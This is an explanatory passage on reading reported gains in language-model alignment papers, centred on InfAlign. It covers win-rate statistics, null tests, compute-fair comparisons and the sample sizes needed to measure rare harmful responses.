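The summarisation result is the most informative about the central idea. When the researchers trained on plain ranks and counted ordinary wins, their method only matched the best rivals on summaries. The 8% gain appeared when they trained for best-of-4 and measured best-of-4, so it seems to come from matching the training to how the model is used. On helpfulness and harmlessness, training on plain ranks already beat the rivals on ordinary win rate, so the ranking step may account for part of those gains.

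A gain reported as "up to" some amount gives only the largest gap, without showing where on the curve it occurred or how big the gap usually was. A method gains "up to 5 points" whether it leads by 5 points at every KL or by 5 points at one KL and half a point elsewhere. The abstract's "up to 3-8%" covers the largest gains on three tasks, so 3% is the largest gain on helpfulness, not the least that a user can expect. The paper's conclusion omits "up to" and states that the method outperforms existing ones by 3–8%.

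Another version of the paper reports 8–12% for best-of-N and 4–9% for worst-of-N. The headline figure differs between the two versions by about as much as the gain itself. Different comparison methods, training runs or plotted points could explain the change.

### Questions to ask about a reported gain

Most of the statistical questions have short answers, and a paper that leaves them out makes its gain hard to interpret:

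- Is the gain in points or per cent, and is it over 50%, over the old model or over the best rival?
- How many prompts did the judge see, and did both methods answer the same ones?
- Does the margin of error apply to the gap itself, and does it group repeated responses by prompt?
- How many times did the researchers train each method?
- Did they choose the setting, seed or saved model on the same prompts that produced the reported gain?

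A *null test* can reveal mistakes that these answers miss. The evaluator draws two sets of responses from the same model and runs them through the whole comparison as if they came from different methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a test, adapted from Kaplan (2026). In a win-rate evaluation, the null test should give about 50%. If it gives 54% with a margin of ±2, the procedure favours one side, perhaps because of the order of the responses. A 3-point gain from the same procedure then means little.

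The evaluator should also decide beforehand how large a gain would matter. Suppose a developer wouldn't change methods for a gain of less than 2 points. A measured gap of 0.5 ± 1 points then shows that the methods are equivalent for practical purposes. A gap of 0.5 ± 6 points is too imprecise to show whether the methods differ by that much, although papers often describe both results as "no significant difference".

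Whether a gain is worth having depends partly on how much computing it takes. In InfAlign, scoring 100 baseline responses per prompt took about 29% of the total training time. A fair comparison would give the competing method the same amount of computing. InfAlign includes one such comparison, with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that also draws many responses per prompt. With an equal number of scored responses, InfAlign's method did better on best-of-4 and about the same on ordinary win rate. A gain is also worth less to users if it comes with longer responses or more refusals of harmless requests.

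A higher worst-of-4 win rate doesn't show that a model produced fewer harmful responses, which is what matters most for harmlessness. Suppose 2% of a model's responses are harmful. The worst of four is then harmful about 7.8% of the time. If a new method halves the rate to 1%, this falls to 3.9%. With a judge that only labels responses harmful or harmless, and counts equal labels as ties, the win rate rises by just 1.9 points. A change in the tone of refusals could easily move the win rate by more than that.

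InfAlign reports one reassuring test on this point. The researchers added "Sorry, I can't help you with that" to the preferred responses in the harmlessness training data, then to the *rejected* responses in a test set. Reward models trained with InfAlign's ranking step kept more of their accuracy than ordinary ones, so they relied less on the apology. However, the test covers only the reward models and doesn't measure how many harmful responses the trained policies produce.

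When harmful responses are rare, measuring their rate takes a fairly large sample. Detecting a fall from 10% to 5% with 80% power takes about 430 labelled responses per model, and a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. If raters find no harmful responses among 500, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%. An automated judge can do some of the labelling if the evaluator measures the judge's errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites work by Feng and colleagues (2026) on calibrating an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a set limit. A developer deciding whether to release a model can use a limit like that more directly than a win rate.
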